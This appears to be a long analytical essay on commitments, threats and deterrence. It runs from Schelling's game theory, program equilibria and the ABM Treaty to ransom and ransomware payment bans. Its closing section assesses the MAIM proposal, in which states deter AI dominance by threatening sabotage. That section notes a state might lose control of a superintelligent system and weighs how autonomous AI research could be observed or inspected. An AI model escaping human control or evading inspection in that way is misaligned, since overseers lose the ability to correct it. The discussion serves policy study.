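|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column moves first, only Row has to promise anything.

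1. Without a promise, Row will defect whatever Column does. Column gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so Column defects and both get 1.
2. Suppose Row promises to cooperate if Column does. Column now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so both cooperate and get 2.
3. Row would gain 1 by cheating, so any penalty above 1 makes the promise believable.

The promise has to be conditional. If Row promised to cooperate whatever happened, Column would defect and get 3.

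If Row and Column move at the same time, both need to promise. Column would take advantage of a promise from Row alone, and Row can't make his promise depend on a move he hasn't seen. The usual solution is a contract that binds neither party until both have signed.

One unconditional promise is enough when only one side is tempted. If Column's payoff for defecting against a cooperative Row falls from 3 to 1, Column would like to cooperate but is afraid to, because Row still gains by defecting. If Row binds himself to cooperate, Column can safely do the same, and both get 2 instead of 1.

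### Enforcing a promise without a court

Two donors each agree to give $1,000,000 to the Red Cross if the other does the same. Whoever gives second can save $1,000,000 by cheating. Schelling proposed splitting the gifts into many small ones, so that neither donor risks more than one instalment. Suppose each donor is to give 100 instalments of $10,000 and values each of the other's instalments at $15,000. A donor who cheats in the first round saves $10,000 but loses 99 further exchanges, each worth a net $5,000, or $495,000 in all.

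The temptation to cheat returns in the last round, when the second donor has nothing more to lose, so the first has no reason to pay. If both know which round is the last, they can reason backwards from it, as in the chain-store paradox, and the whole arrangement fails. Small exchanges work better when the parties expect further business or aren't sure which exchange will be the last. Schelling also advised adversaries who hope for a large settlement to keep some minor issues open for practice. If only the biggest issue is left, neither side may dare to propose talks for fear of seeming too eager.

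A hostage can serve as the penalty for breaking a promise. In the game above, Row could hand Column something that Row values at more than 1 and would forfeit by cheating. It should be worth little to Column, who might otherwise find a pretext to keep it. Schelling's most extravagant proposal was to send every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia, with each year's group arriving before the last one left. He thought this would rule out an American nuclear attack, but doubted that the Russians would be quite sure of it. Similarly, a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court can't prove that he doesn't secretly dislike her.

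The parties also have to be able to tell whether someone has kept a promise. A government that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible" has promised nothing that anyone can check, so the agreement might name a figure. An employer who can't observe a salesman's effort pays him a commission on sales, although sales also depend on luck. If the parties can't find anything to check, they can try to remove the temptation to break the promise. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it useless to both, and two thieves can tear a treasure map in half so that neither can use it alone.

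A third party can sometimes enforce an agreement as a court would. According to a 1929 article that Schelling cited, an association of garment makers enforced its price agreement by paying racketeers to bomb firms that undercut it. A mediator can also help by collecting two secret offers and announcing only whether they are compatible. The two sides could not do this by themselves, because neither could convincingly promise to forget the other's offer after reading it.

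### Promises that depend on each other

Schelling's two-signature contract needs someone to enforce it. Later theorists asked whether two players could cooperate in a single simultaneous Prisoner's Dilemma if each could see the rule that bound the other. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that a conditional commitment, unlike an unconditional one, is enough to overcome the dilemma, but is typically much harder to construct.

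Part of the difficulty is that conditional promises can be circular. If both players say "I'll cooperate if and only if you do", their statements are consistent with both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If Row says this and Column says "I'll cooperate if and only if you defect", no outcome is consistent with both statements.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz avoided this circularity by having the players submit computer programs that can read each other's code. Both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise.

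1. The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2.
2. If Row submits anything else, Column's program defects, and Row gets at most 1.
3. The same holds for Column, so neither gains by switching.

Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. He proved that programs can support any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least as much as that player could guarantee alone. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) recounts that Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet obtained a similar result in 2010. Instead of programs, they used general commitment devices that they designed to overcome the circularity. They also covered voluntary commitment, where a player may choose to play the original game instead.

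These theorems show that cooperation is possible, but they don't predict it. In the game above, mutual defection is also a program equilibrium, and so is a lopsided deal worth 1.2 to Row and 2.4 to Column. The players still have to settle on one equilibrium, and each may try to commit first to the deal it prefers.

The exact-copy program is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant change, such as an added comment, would make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes two more robust designs. The first cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. The second cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move.

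When two programs of the second kind meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and the rest copy it, so both players get 2. A program that always defects would average only 1.1 against such a program. With three players, however, each simulation starts almost two new ones, so the number of simulations keeps growing.

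All these designs assume that the program a player shows is the one that will run. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists the ways this can fail. For example, the other side may be unable to inspect all of it, or the code's owner may change it after the inspection. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing one's commitments or source code may be impractical. In the experiments in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that analysed an opponent's code and adapted to it. But the rules guaranteed that each model saw its opponent's real program, which is the hardest thing to arrange elsewhere.

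Some conditional commitments need no software. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. A shop that cuts its price then gains no customers, because the others match the cut automatically. Every shop can therefore charge the monopoly price, which solves the shops' dilemma but makes their customers pay more.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

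A man goes downstairs with a gun to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling saw the same danger between nuclear powers, and he asked whether this reasoning could turn a small fear on each side into a large one.

In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side, and an attack by both is worth 0. A successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim. Each side also has a known probability *P* of attacking even when it has decided not to, through irrationality or accident. If the other side has decided to hold back:

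1. Holding back gives 1 with probability 1 − *P* and −*h* with probability *P*, which averages 1 − *P* − *Ph*.
2. Attacking gives *h* with probability 1 − *P* and 0 otherwise, which averages *h*(1 − *P*).
3. Holding back is better if *P* is less than 1 − *h*.

(If the side might itself attack by accident, holding back gives a mixture of these two averages. That narrows the gap between the choices but can't change which is better.)

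In Schelling's example *h* is 0.5, so the limit is also 0.5. If both sides have a 20 per cent chance of an unintended attack, they hold back, and the risk of war comes only from those two chances. If either side's chance is above 50 per cent, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first, foreseeing this, attacks too. The fears either add nothing to the risk of war or make war certain, and they don't build on one another.

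In the model, a side can also gain by giving up the ability to attack by surprise. Suppose A has a 20 per cent chance of an unintended attack and B has a 60 per cent chance. A would average 0.20 by attacking and 0.12 by holding back, so A attacks, B anticipates it, and both get 0. If B could see that A was unable to attack by surprise, A would get nothing by attacking and average 0.08 by holding back. Both sides would then choose to hold back and be better off.

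Schelling did find that warning systems could make each side's fear increase the other's. A system can miss a real attack or mistake a flock of seagulls for one, and adjusting it to make one error rarer makes the other more common. A side that grows more afraid will accept more false alarms. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other side a reason to make its own system more sensitive. Each side is responding sensibly, but together they make war more likely. If the sides are identical, what one gains from surprise the other loses, so each side's average payoff equals the chance that neither attacks. If each has a 5 per cent chance of attacking for other reasons, adding a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm on each side reduces that payoff from 0.90 to 0.73.

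The two sides would therefore gain by agreeing to make their systems less sensitive, but neither could check how long the other's officers would wait before acting on a warning. Schelling thought they might do better to improve the equipment, even if the richer side had to pay for both. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

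A simpler example, which isn't Schelling's, shows why the safety of weapons matters. Suppose a side loses 20 if it strikes first, 100 if it is struck first, and nothing if there is peace. If it puts the chance of being attacked at *p*, its expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, so it strikes once *p* is above 0.2. If it protects its forces well enough to cut the loss from being struck first to 40, it strikes only once *p* is above 0.5. The other side then has less reason to fear an attack, which should also lower *p*.

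### Protecting weapons instead of cities

Schelling concluded that equal forces are not enough for stability. Two gunfighters in the Old West could be equally armed, but whoever shot first survived. If each could be sure of living long enough to shoot back, neither would gain by drawing first. Likewise, nuclear deterrence is stable only if neither side can destroy the other's ability to retaliate.

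Schelling's reasoning reversed some common ideas about disarmament. A weapon that can kill civilians but can't hit the enemy's missiles gives its owner no reason to strike first. An accurate weapon that is itself exposed to attack is more dangerous, because its owner has to use it early or lose it. A missile submarine that nobody could find would be reassuring, and Schelling thought the United States should search for ways to detect submarines while hoping that no such method existed. A defence with a 50 per cent chance of saving a city would be little comfort, but one that saved half the missile force could be enough to deter an attack.

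Larger missile forces could be safer than small ones. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target.

| Missiles the defender has | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker must fire |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Just over 1/2 | Just over 200 |
| 400 | Just over 3/4 | Over 800 |
| 800 | Just over 7/8 | Over 2,400 |

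Schelling warned that this reasoning was too simple to be a strong argument for an arms race. The reasoning also assumes one warhead per missile. In 1970 the United States began deploying missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. With ten warheads per missile, an attacker could deliver 2,400 warheads from 240 missiles, and the defender's 800 missiles would look less safe.

Schelling argued that enemies could cooperate on such matters without trusting each other, a case he developed with Morton Halperin in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Inspection, for example, could help a government prove its innocence as well as expose cheating. In a crisis, both sides might badly want to show that their bombers were not on the way. He therefore advised building more inspection capacity than a peacetime agreement needed.

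He also considered the American objection that, if neither country could disarm the other, the Soviet Union might stop believing that the United States would risk destruction to defend its allies. Schelling replied that threats of limited retaliation would become easier to believe, because each side would be less likely to mistake a small strike for the start of an all-out one. His reply is plausible, but it reduces one danger by making smaller nuclear attacks more thinkable.

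### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Schelling described the balance of terror as a huge exchange of hostages, in which each government has the other's population within reach without having to move anyone. A country that defends its cities takes its hostages back. The defence may also frighten its rival, because it gives the country more reason to strike first. A modest defence works much better against a weakened force than against a full one. Suppose it can stop 100 warheads. If the rival launches 1,000, 900 get through. If the country has struck first and left the rival with 150, only 50 get through.

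In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which banned nationwide defences against long-range missiles. Each country could have two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, one protecting its capital and the other a missile field. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, while the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and shut the site down in 1976. The treaty also banned testing defences based at sea, in the air or in space.

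The treaty provided for no inspectors on the ground. Each country watched the other mainly by satellite, and both agreed not to hide what they were doing. This worked for large objects. In 1983 American intelligence satellites detected a big radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders. Detecting the breach did not force the Soviet government to correct it. The government denied breaking the treaty until 1989, when it admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down.

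Critics objected that the treaty deliberately left whole populations exposed. Donald Brennan, an American strategist, popularised the acronym MAD, for "mutual assured destruction", to ridicule the policy. Deterrence offers no protection against an accidental launch or a leader who doesn't mind retaliation, and holding civilians hostage is hard to defend morally. In 1983 President Reagan called for research into defences that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The critics were right about the danger to civilians, but their alternative required a defence that could stop nearly every warhead, since even a few would kill millions. No such defence existed, and a partial one would have created the incentive to strike first that the treaty was meant to remove.

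It is harder to judge how much the treaty itself contributed to stability. Both countries added thousands of warheads in the years after signing it, so it didn't end the arms race. It may also have banned missile defenses that neither could yet build well, as the early closure of the American site suggests.

Either country could leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave that notice in December 2001, saying that the United States needed to defend itself against small missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states, and the treaty ended in June 2002. The next day Russia abandoned START II, which had not yet taken effect and would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

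### Promises about future strength

James Fearon argued in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) that a government that can't bind its successors, or even itself in a few years' time, may be unable to prevent a war that both sides would rather avoid. War is destructive, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon identified several reasons why they might still fail to reach one, including that they can't commit to keeping it.

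Suppose A and B share land that yields 100 a year for the next ten years. If they fight, the winner takes all of it from then on, and each loses 10. Today they have equal chances of winning, but from next year A will have an 80 per cent chance.

1. If B fights now, it expects half of 1,000, less 10, or 490. So does A.
2. If they divide the land equally for ten years, each gets 500, so both prefer this to war.
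3. Next year, A could expect 710 from a war over the remaining nine years, but only 450 from keeping the agreement. A will demand more, and B will have to settle for as little as 170.
4. Even if A gives B the whole 100 this year, B can count on only 270 in all. B therefore fights now.

Neither side has misjudged the other. A may sincerely want to share equally, but it can't prove that it will still want to when it is stronger.

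The same problem can arise from the advantage of surprise. Suppose the land is worth 100, war still costs each side 10, and whoever attacks first has a 65 per cent chance of winning. Each side then expects 55 from attacking first, and no division of 100 can give both 55. If better-protected forces cut the attacker's chance to 60 per cent or less, an equal division again gives both sides at least as much as attacking would. Schelling's case for protecting weapons can therefore be restated as a condition for peaceful bargaining.

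Powell later argued that the main commitment problems behind wars tend to come from large, rapid shifts in power. The argument is logically sound, but researchers have tested it directly in relatively few cases. The political scientist David Lake objected that the argument explains the 2003 Iraq War poorly, partly because it treats each state as a single rational decision-maker.

An arms agreement might prevent the war between A and B without stopping A's rise. If A limits its forces so that its chance of winning grows only to 55 per cent, B can expect at least 395 from the last nine years. Adding all of this year's 100 gives B 495, more than it would get by fighting. A would get 505, so it gains too. But B has to be able to see whether A is keeping to the limit, and early enough to fight while the odds are still close to even.

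## Resisting a threat and getting out of a commitment

A threatened party can often protect itself, but most of its defences work only if it uses them early. In his 1956 essay, Schelling explained a threat using a game between two players, North and East. He gave no numbers, so these payoffs are illustrative.

| What happens | North gets | East gets |
|---|---|---|
| North leaves things as they are | 1 | 3 |
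| North moves and East does nothing | 3 | 1 |
| North moves and East retaliates | 0 | 0 |

If East makes no threat, North moves and gets 3, because East would then rather keep his 1 than retaliate. If East first commits himself to retaliating, North would get 1 by staying and 0 by moving, so he stays and East gets 3.

### Defences in order of timing

According to Schelling, North's best defence is to move before East makes the threat. East then has nothing to deter, and retaliating would only lose him 1.

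If North can't move yet, he can commit himself to moving. A threat from East would then only ensure that both get nothing. Schelling's example is a police officer with numbered tickets that nobody can erase. If the officer writes down the car's licence number before speaking to the driver, the driver is too late to threaten him. A government can begin an invasion with a small advance force that couldn't win by itself but would be humiliating to withdraw. It can then prepare the main force without inviting a deterrent threat. This defence fails if East is committing himself at the same moment.

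North can also make sure the threat never reaches him. A racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home, and a kidnapper can't collect a ransom if he can't contact the family. Schelling suggested a law that would confine a kidnapping victim's friends and relatives as soon as the kidnapping occurs, though he admitted it might be impractical.

Another defence is to be unable to do what the threatener wants. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver couldn't control the alarm and locks. Banks put time locks on their vaults, and Yale didn't let instructors change a grade once they had recorded it. This defence works only if the threatener knows about the restriction beforehand. A robber who hasn't read the sign may still point a gun at the driver, who is then worse off for being unable to open the locks.

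Threats can also depend on which issues the parties discuss together. If two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, one might threaten to raise some other tariff purely as a punishment. The threat is harder to make if the other side's representatives have no authority to discuss anything else. Holding the talks in public can also discourage a threat that its maker wouldn't want others to hear.

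In another of Schelling's examples, A and B would both benefit from two projects. Each costs 3 and is worth 2 to A and 4 to B, and either A or B has to carry it out alone.

1. If they consider the projects separately, A won't do either, because each would cost A more than it is worth. B does both. A gets 4 and B gets 2.
2. If B can link the projects, and commit himself to abandoning both unless A does one, A gets 1 by agreeing and 0 by refusing. A agrees, and B gets 5.

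A therefore gains by keeping the projects apart.

North can also share the loss with others. If an insurer would pay him more than 1 after any retaliation, he would move despite the threat, and East would have no reason to threaten him. Insurance that covers the cost of giving in has the opposite effect. A family whose insurer will reimburse a ransom has less reason to refuse to pay it.

### Why disbelief has to come early

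In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling observed that threats often can't control madmen or small children. Other people can try to get the same protection from threats by seeming too stubborn to listen or too foolish to understand.

East gets 1 if he makes no threat, 3 if he makes one that works and 0 if North ignores it. The threat is therefore worth making only if East thinks North is less than two-thirds likely to ignore it. If North seems more stubborn than that, East makes no threat and North gets 3.

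Once East has committed himself, North can no longer influence him by being stubborn. If North ignores the threat, North gets 0 instead of 1. Schelling thought genuine disbelief might be the best protection, because it is more convincing than pretence. But a person who really doesn't believe in threats will also ignore one from somebody who has already committed himself, and both will lose.

### How being worse off can protect

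Suppose the existing situation is worth −1 to North instead of 1, and the other payoffs are the same. East's threat now gives North a choice between −1 and 0, so he would move even if he were sure that East would retaliate. East can work out that a threat would leave him with 0 instead of 1, so he doesn't make one. North moves and gets 3, which is 2 more than he got before his alternative to moving became worse.

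This depends on East having no better threat or offer. If his retaliation could leave North with −2, North would not move and would get −1. Schelling also assumed that the players couldn't pay each other. If they can, East might threaten to retaliate and offer North 1.5 for not moving. North would accept, since he would get 0.5 instead of 0, and East would keep 1.5 instead of 1. North would then have done better with the original payoffs, which gave him 1 even when he yielded to the threat.

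Being unable to make a binding promise can protect people too. Suppose North and East have to settle two issues, and they disagree about the first but want the same result on the second. East could threaten to spoil the second unless North gives way on the first. North can avoid this by settling the second issue before the first, because East then has nothing left to spoil. But Schelling pointed out that this fails if North can make a binding promise to give way on the first issue, since East can demand that promise before they settle the second.

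The secret ballot protects voters in a similar way, because it leaves them unable to prove how they voted. Until 1872 British voters declared their choice in public, so a landlord could evict a tenant who had voted against the landlord's candidate. Secrecy has to be compulsory because a landlord would otherwise demand to see the ballot paper and treat refusal as evidence of disobedience.

A landlord could still threaten to raise every rent in the village if his candidate lost. But a single vote is unlikely to change the result, so this threat gives each tenant much less reason to obey.

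### Does refusing to pay reduce kidnapping?

A government that refuses to pay any ransom hopes that kidnappers will choose other victims. Like disbelief in a threat, the policy has to influence kidnappers before they act, and it does not help anyone they have already taken.

The strongest statistical support comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They studied three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. From 2001 to 2013, successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged between 64 and 87 per cent more kidnappings, depending on the group. For 1978 to 2013, the estimates were between 26 and 57 per cent. These effects are large, but the countries chose their own policies, and those that made concessions may also have differed in other ways, such as how many of their citizens worked in dangerous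 places.

Two years earlier, Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation had called the evidence that refusing concessions deters kidnappers "meager and unconvincing", as The Times of Israel reported. He still saw good reasons to refuse, but thought that destroying the groups responsible was the most effective way to reduce kidnapping. The later study weakens his judgement but does not settle the question.

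Terrorists may also want something other than money. *Four Myths About Ransoms* argues that most terrorist groups take hostages mainly for intimidation and propaganda, and usually ask for money only after making political demands. The Islamic State group did not demand ransoms for 17 hostages in Syria until many months after capturing them. Refusing to pay would do little to deter such a group, although refusing political concessions might do more.

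Italy's kidnappers had a stronger interest in money, and the country tried to stop ransoms with a March 1991 law that allowed the authorities to freeze the assets of kidnapping victims and their immediate families. In *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, a study centred on the Calabrian mafia, Barbieri and Mete (2021) counted kidnappings for ransom across the country.

| Period | Kidnappings | Average per year |
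|---|---|---|
| 1974–84 | 511 | 46 |
| 1985–94 | 102 | 10 |

After 1994 the crime largely disappeared. The law may have contributed, but it can't explain the earlier fall from 46 to ten a year, most of which happened before 1991. Barbieri and Mete treat the freeze as only one part of the explanation, along with the growth of the drug trade, changes in Italian politics and the behaviour of the police. The mafia used kidnapping to show that it controlled a territory as well as to make money.

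The law was hard on the families of people already held captive. The Irish Times' *The ransom option* describes how Giuseppe Soffiantini's family received a photograph of him naked and badly bruised. Many such families would gladly have paid, but the state held that the good of society came first. After public protests over his case and another, Senator Luigi Manconi proposed making ransom payments legal again, calling the decision a "tragic choice".

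### Banning ransomware payments

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment. A victim may do best by paying, but all potential victims would be safer if criminals expected none of them to pay. Governments that ban ransom payments are trying to give potential victims a shared reputation for refusing to pay.

The United Kingdom is preparing such a ban but had not enacted it by early December 2026. The UK government's *Ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) reports that a consultation begun in January 2025 received 273 responses. Nearly three-quarters of respondents supported a targeted ban. In 2026 the plan seemed to be in trouble, and Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might* noted that it was missing from the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative programme.

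On 3 December 2026 the government confirmed that it would go ahead with the ban on ransomware payments. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware cyber attacks* (2026) says that the ban will cover hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. The government intends to include it in the National Security Bill, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* reports that it gave no timetable. The ban will also apply when criminals steal data without encrypting it, and organisations that break it may face fines.

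Other parts of the plan are weaker than before, as Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, explains.

| | Earlier proposals | December 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies and critical infrastructure | May not pay | May not pay |
| Other victims who want to pay | Must tell the government first, so that it can block payments that breach sanctions | No notice required before paying |
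| Reporting attacks | Officials hoped to require it of all victims | Medium and large organisations must report within 72 hours, and again after 28 days |

Criminals can be deterred only if they know who is unable to pay. They can recognise a hospital, but Martin reports that the government won't publish a full list of the infrastructure operators covered. Suppose an attack costs a gang $10,000, the usual ransom is $100,000, and 30 per cent of victims pay. The gang takes in an average of $30,000 per attack. If one victim in ten can no longer pay, and the gang can't tell which, its average falls only to $27,000, which is still well above the cost of an attack, so it has no reason to spare anyone.

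Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) describes a workshop that the British think tank RUSI held in early 2025 with 38 participants, mostly senior industry figures. Some doubted that a ban would greatly reduce attacks, because most attackers are opportunistic and British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world total. Gangs that do choose their victims carefully may turn to private firms that can still pay.

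The share of victims who pay was already falling without a ban. Help Net Security cites figures from the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis showing that fewer than 30 per cent paid in 2025, the lowest rate on record. A ban on payments by public bodies may therefore change less than it appears to, especially since many of them already have policies against paying.

The ban could further harm organisations already under attack. If refusing would cost a council £5 million in disruption and paying would cost £1 million, only a fine above £4 million would make refusing cheaper. A hospital may also have patients' lives at stake. The government might then be reluctant to punish it for paying, and a hospital that expected leniency would have less reason to obey.

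A ban can also lead victims to pay in secret. Many attacks already go unreported, and in a ministerial answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime and Cybersecurity* (2026), the government said it had no single authoritative estimate of how many victims pay. An organisation that paid illegally and reported the payment would be admitting to an offence. If it kept the payment secret, the gang could demand more money by threatening to reveal it. The duty to report attacks may help investigators, but organisations that paid would still have a reason to hide the payment.

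The case for banning ransom payments is strongest if many countries adopt a ban together, criminals can see whom it covers, and victims get enough help to recover without paying. The British plan includes £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses, but the plan alone is unlikely to make ransomware unprofitable.

### Undoing a threat that has failed

Suppose East commits himself to retaliating if North moves, but North never receives the threat and moves anyway. The threat can no longer deter North, and carrying it out would leave both with nothing. If East lets the move stand, North gets 3 and East gets 1. If North moves back, North gets 1 and East gets 3. Both want to avoid retaliation, but they disagree about how because, as at the start, each prefers the outcome that gives him 3.

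If East has staked his reputation on retaliating, giving way also makes his next commitment harder to believe. Schelling therefore said that a bargainer who has to concede should look for an excuse, preferably a reinterpretation of the original commitment that even the opponent finds persuasive.

An opponent can help a party get out of its commitment. Suppose a union has promised its members a wage rise equal to the growth in productivity, which everyone took to mean 8 per cent. A strike would cost the union 10 units. Accepting 5 per cent would cost it 6 in wages and 7 in reputation, so it prefers to strike. The employer might point out that output per worker rose by 8 per cent, but output per hour by only 5. If people accept that the union could have meant output per hour, the damage to its reputation might fall to 2. Accepting would then cost 8, and the union would settle.

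The employer must then avoid treating the settlement as proof that the union is weak. Schelling wrote that a bargainer in this position has to "deny himself too great a reward" from the concession, or the other side won't make it. At the end of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba let Khrushchev say he had achieved his aim of protecting it. Robert Kennedy later recalled that his brother told officials not to claim a victory.

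The employer could also use the productivity argument earlier, before the union has decided to concede. This would weaken the union's commitment by making it unclear what would count as breaking it. The union should then resist the new interpretation, even though it might welcome the same excuse later.

An excuse that makes retreat easier also weakens a threat if the other side can see it in advance. In North and East's game, North gets 1 by staying. Moving gets him 3 if East finds an excuse not to retaliate and 0 otherwise, so he will move if he thinks East has more than a one-in-three chance of finding one.

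The British ransomware ban may have a loophole of this kind. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions* reported that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, had promised "national security exemptions", though the Cabinet Office's announcement of December 2026 doesn't mention any. A gang that shut down a power station might expect to be paid under such an exemption because the damage was so great. But without an exemption, the government might have to choose between a long power cut and breaking its own rule.

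## Judging threats between states over advanced AI

The best-known proposal for applying deterrence to AI comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. By superintelligence they mean AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that states can deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to achieving it. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

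Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that alone had superintelligence might quickly invent weapons that could disarm its rivals, including their nuclear forces. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies too. They think the most likely route to either result is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. They conclude that rivals would rather sabotage such a project than wait for it to succeed, and they think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

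They list five kinds of response, in rising order of severity.

| Response | What a rival might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Find out what the project is doing and where it is vulnerable |
| Covert sabotage | Use insiders or hackers to tamper with training data, models or chip factories |
| Overt cyberattack | Disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant |
| Physical attack | Strike the data centres |
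| Wider hostilities | Threaten or attack targets unrelated to AI |

Like other deterrent threats, this one needs an assurance. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states attack only destabilising projects and spare data centres that merely run consumer services. They want rivals to discuss the list of possible attacks in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer civilians, and letting inspectors confirm that a project is harmless.

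### How sabotage differs from nuclear retaliation

The name MAIM suggests a closer resemblance to nuclear deterrence than there is.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | A nuclear attack or an invasion | A research project |
| What rivals can see | Missile silos, bombers and weapons tests | Data centres, but not what runs inside them |
| Disabling first strike | Stability requires that neither side can carry one out | The threat requires that both sides can |
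| Where the line falls | A nuclear explosion is unmistakable | AI takes over research by degrees |

In the third row, MAIM reverses Schelling's advice to protect both sides' missiles. Every advanced project has to stay exposed, and a state that protects its data centres weakens the system.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that the two systems differ and reject criticism that judges MAIM by nuclear standards. They compare it instead to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison gives them limited support, because although the computer worm Stuxnet wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, Iran went on enriching uranium, partly at a plant inside a mountain, which American bombers attacked in 2025.

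Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that victims may not know who sabotaged them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody can trace the attack. This is true of the general risk, but they also want to use early, mild attacks to warn a rival that it has gone too far. A rival that blames its own engineers for a failed training run won't know it has been warned.

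### Seeing the forbidden act

Hendrycks and Khoja name the recursion as the activity most worth deterring, and define it as fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from AI-assisted research. The definition is clear, but a laboratory could approach the line gradually. AI might write most of the code one year, choose some of the experiments the next, and later run whole projects while people approve the results. A state could advance in steps each too small to justify an attack, like the rival in an earlier section that took territory in slices. It could also keep a human nominally in charge.

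In the AI Frontiers commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states can't observe one another's progress as reliably as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires. A satellite can photograph a data centre's cooling equipment, but the building looks much the same whether its computers are being used to design weapons or to answer customers' questions.

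Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. But a cyberattack that blacked out a country would be obvious to everyone, even if nobody had known beforehand what the response would be. A state that threatens to respond to a recursion may not know whether one has happened, and that uncertainty leads to attacks on the wrong projects.

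Suppose 10 of 100 large AI projects are real bids for dominance. Intelligence agencies detect 8 of the 10 but wrongly suspect 9 of the 90 harmless ones. A state that attacked every suspected project would be wrong 9 times in 17. If inspections cut the share of harmless projects wrongly suspected from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the state would be wrong about one time in ten.

### Inspection and its limits

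Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to check what a rival is doing. One is to adapt the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory. Another is for an AI system to examine the code at a data centre and report only whether the project complies, which would protect the owner's other secrets. They also mention joint off-switches and ways to verify where chips are. Hendrycks and Khoja call later work on how to build such measures early but promising.

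Two states would find it hard to agree on an AI system to act as inspector. The host state would worry that the inspector was secretly copying its models, and the other state would worry that the host had tampered with it. Promises would not settle either worry, so both states would have to be able to examine the inspector. Even an inspector that both trusted could only report on the sites it visited, and a state planning a bid for dominance would try to do the work for it at other sites.

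Inspection also makes sabotage easier, because it reveals the location and layout of a government's data centres. A government that agrees to it has to believe that the rival will leave a compliant project alone. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage, rather than goodwill, to give governments a reason to agree to inspections. They think the inspections can later replace much of the spying. This could work if refusing inspection is more dangerous than accepting it. But if hiding a project looks safer than either, the threat will have made verification harder.

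### Acting before it is too late

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI is easy to disrupt. Training requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that give off too much heat to bury easily. Most laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. The chip supply is the least useful of these weaknesses in an emergency, because a project that has started a recursion already has the chips it needed to begin.

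David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, objected that a recursion might last only days or weeks. By Hendrycks and Khoja's account, he thought rivals wouldn't have time to respond once a project had crossed the line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that states could draw an earlier line if those projections proved wrong.

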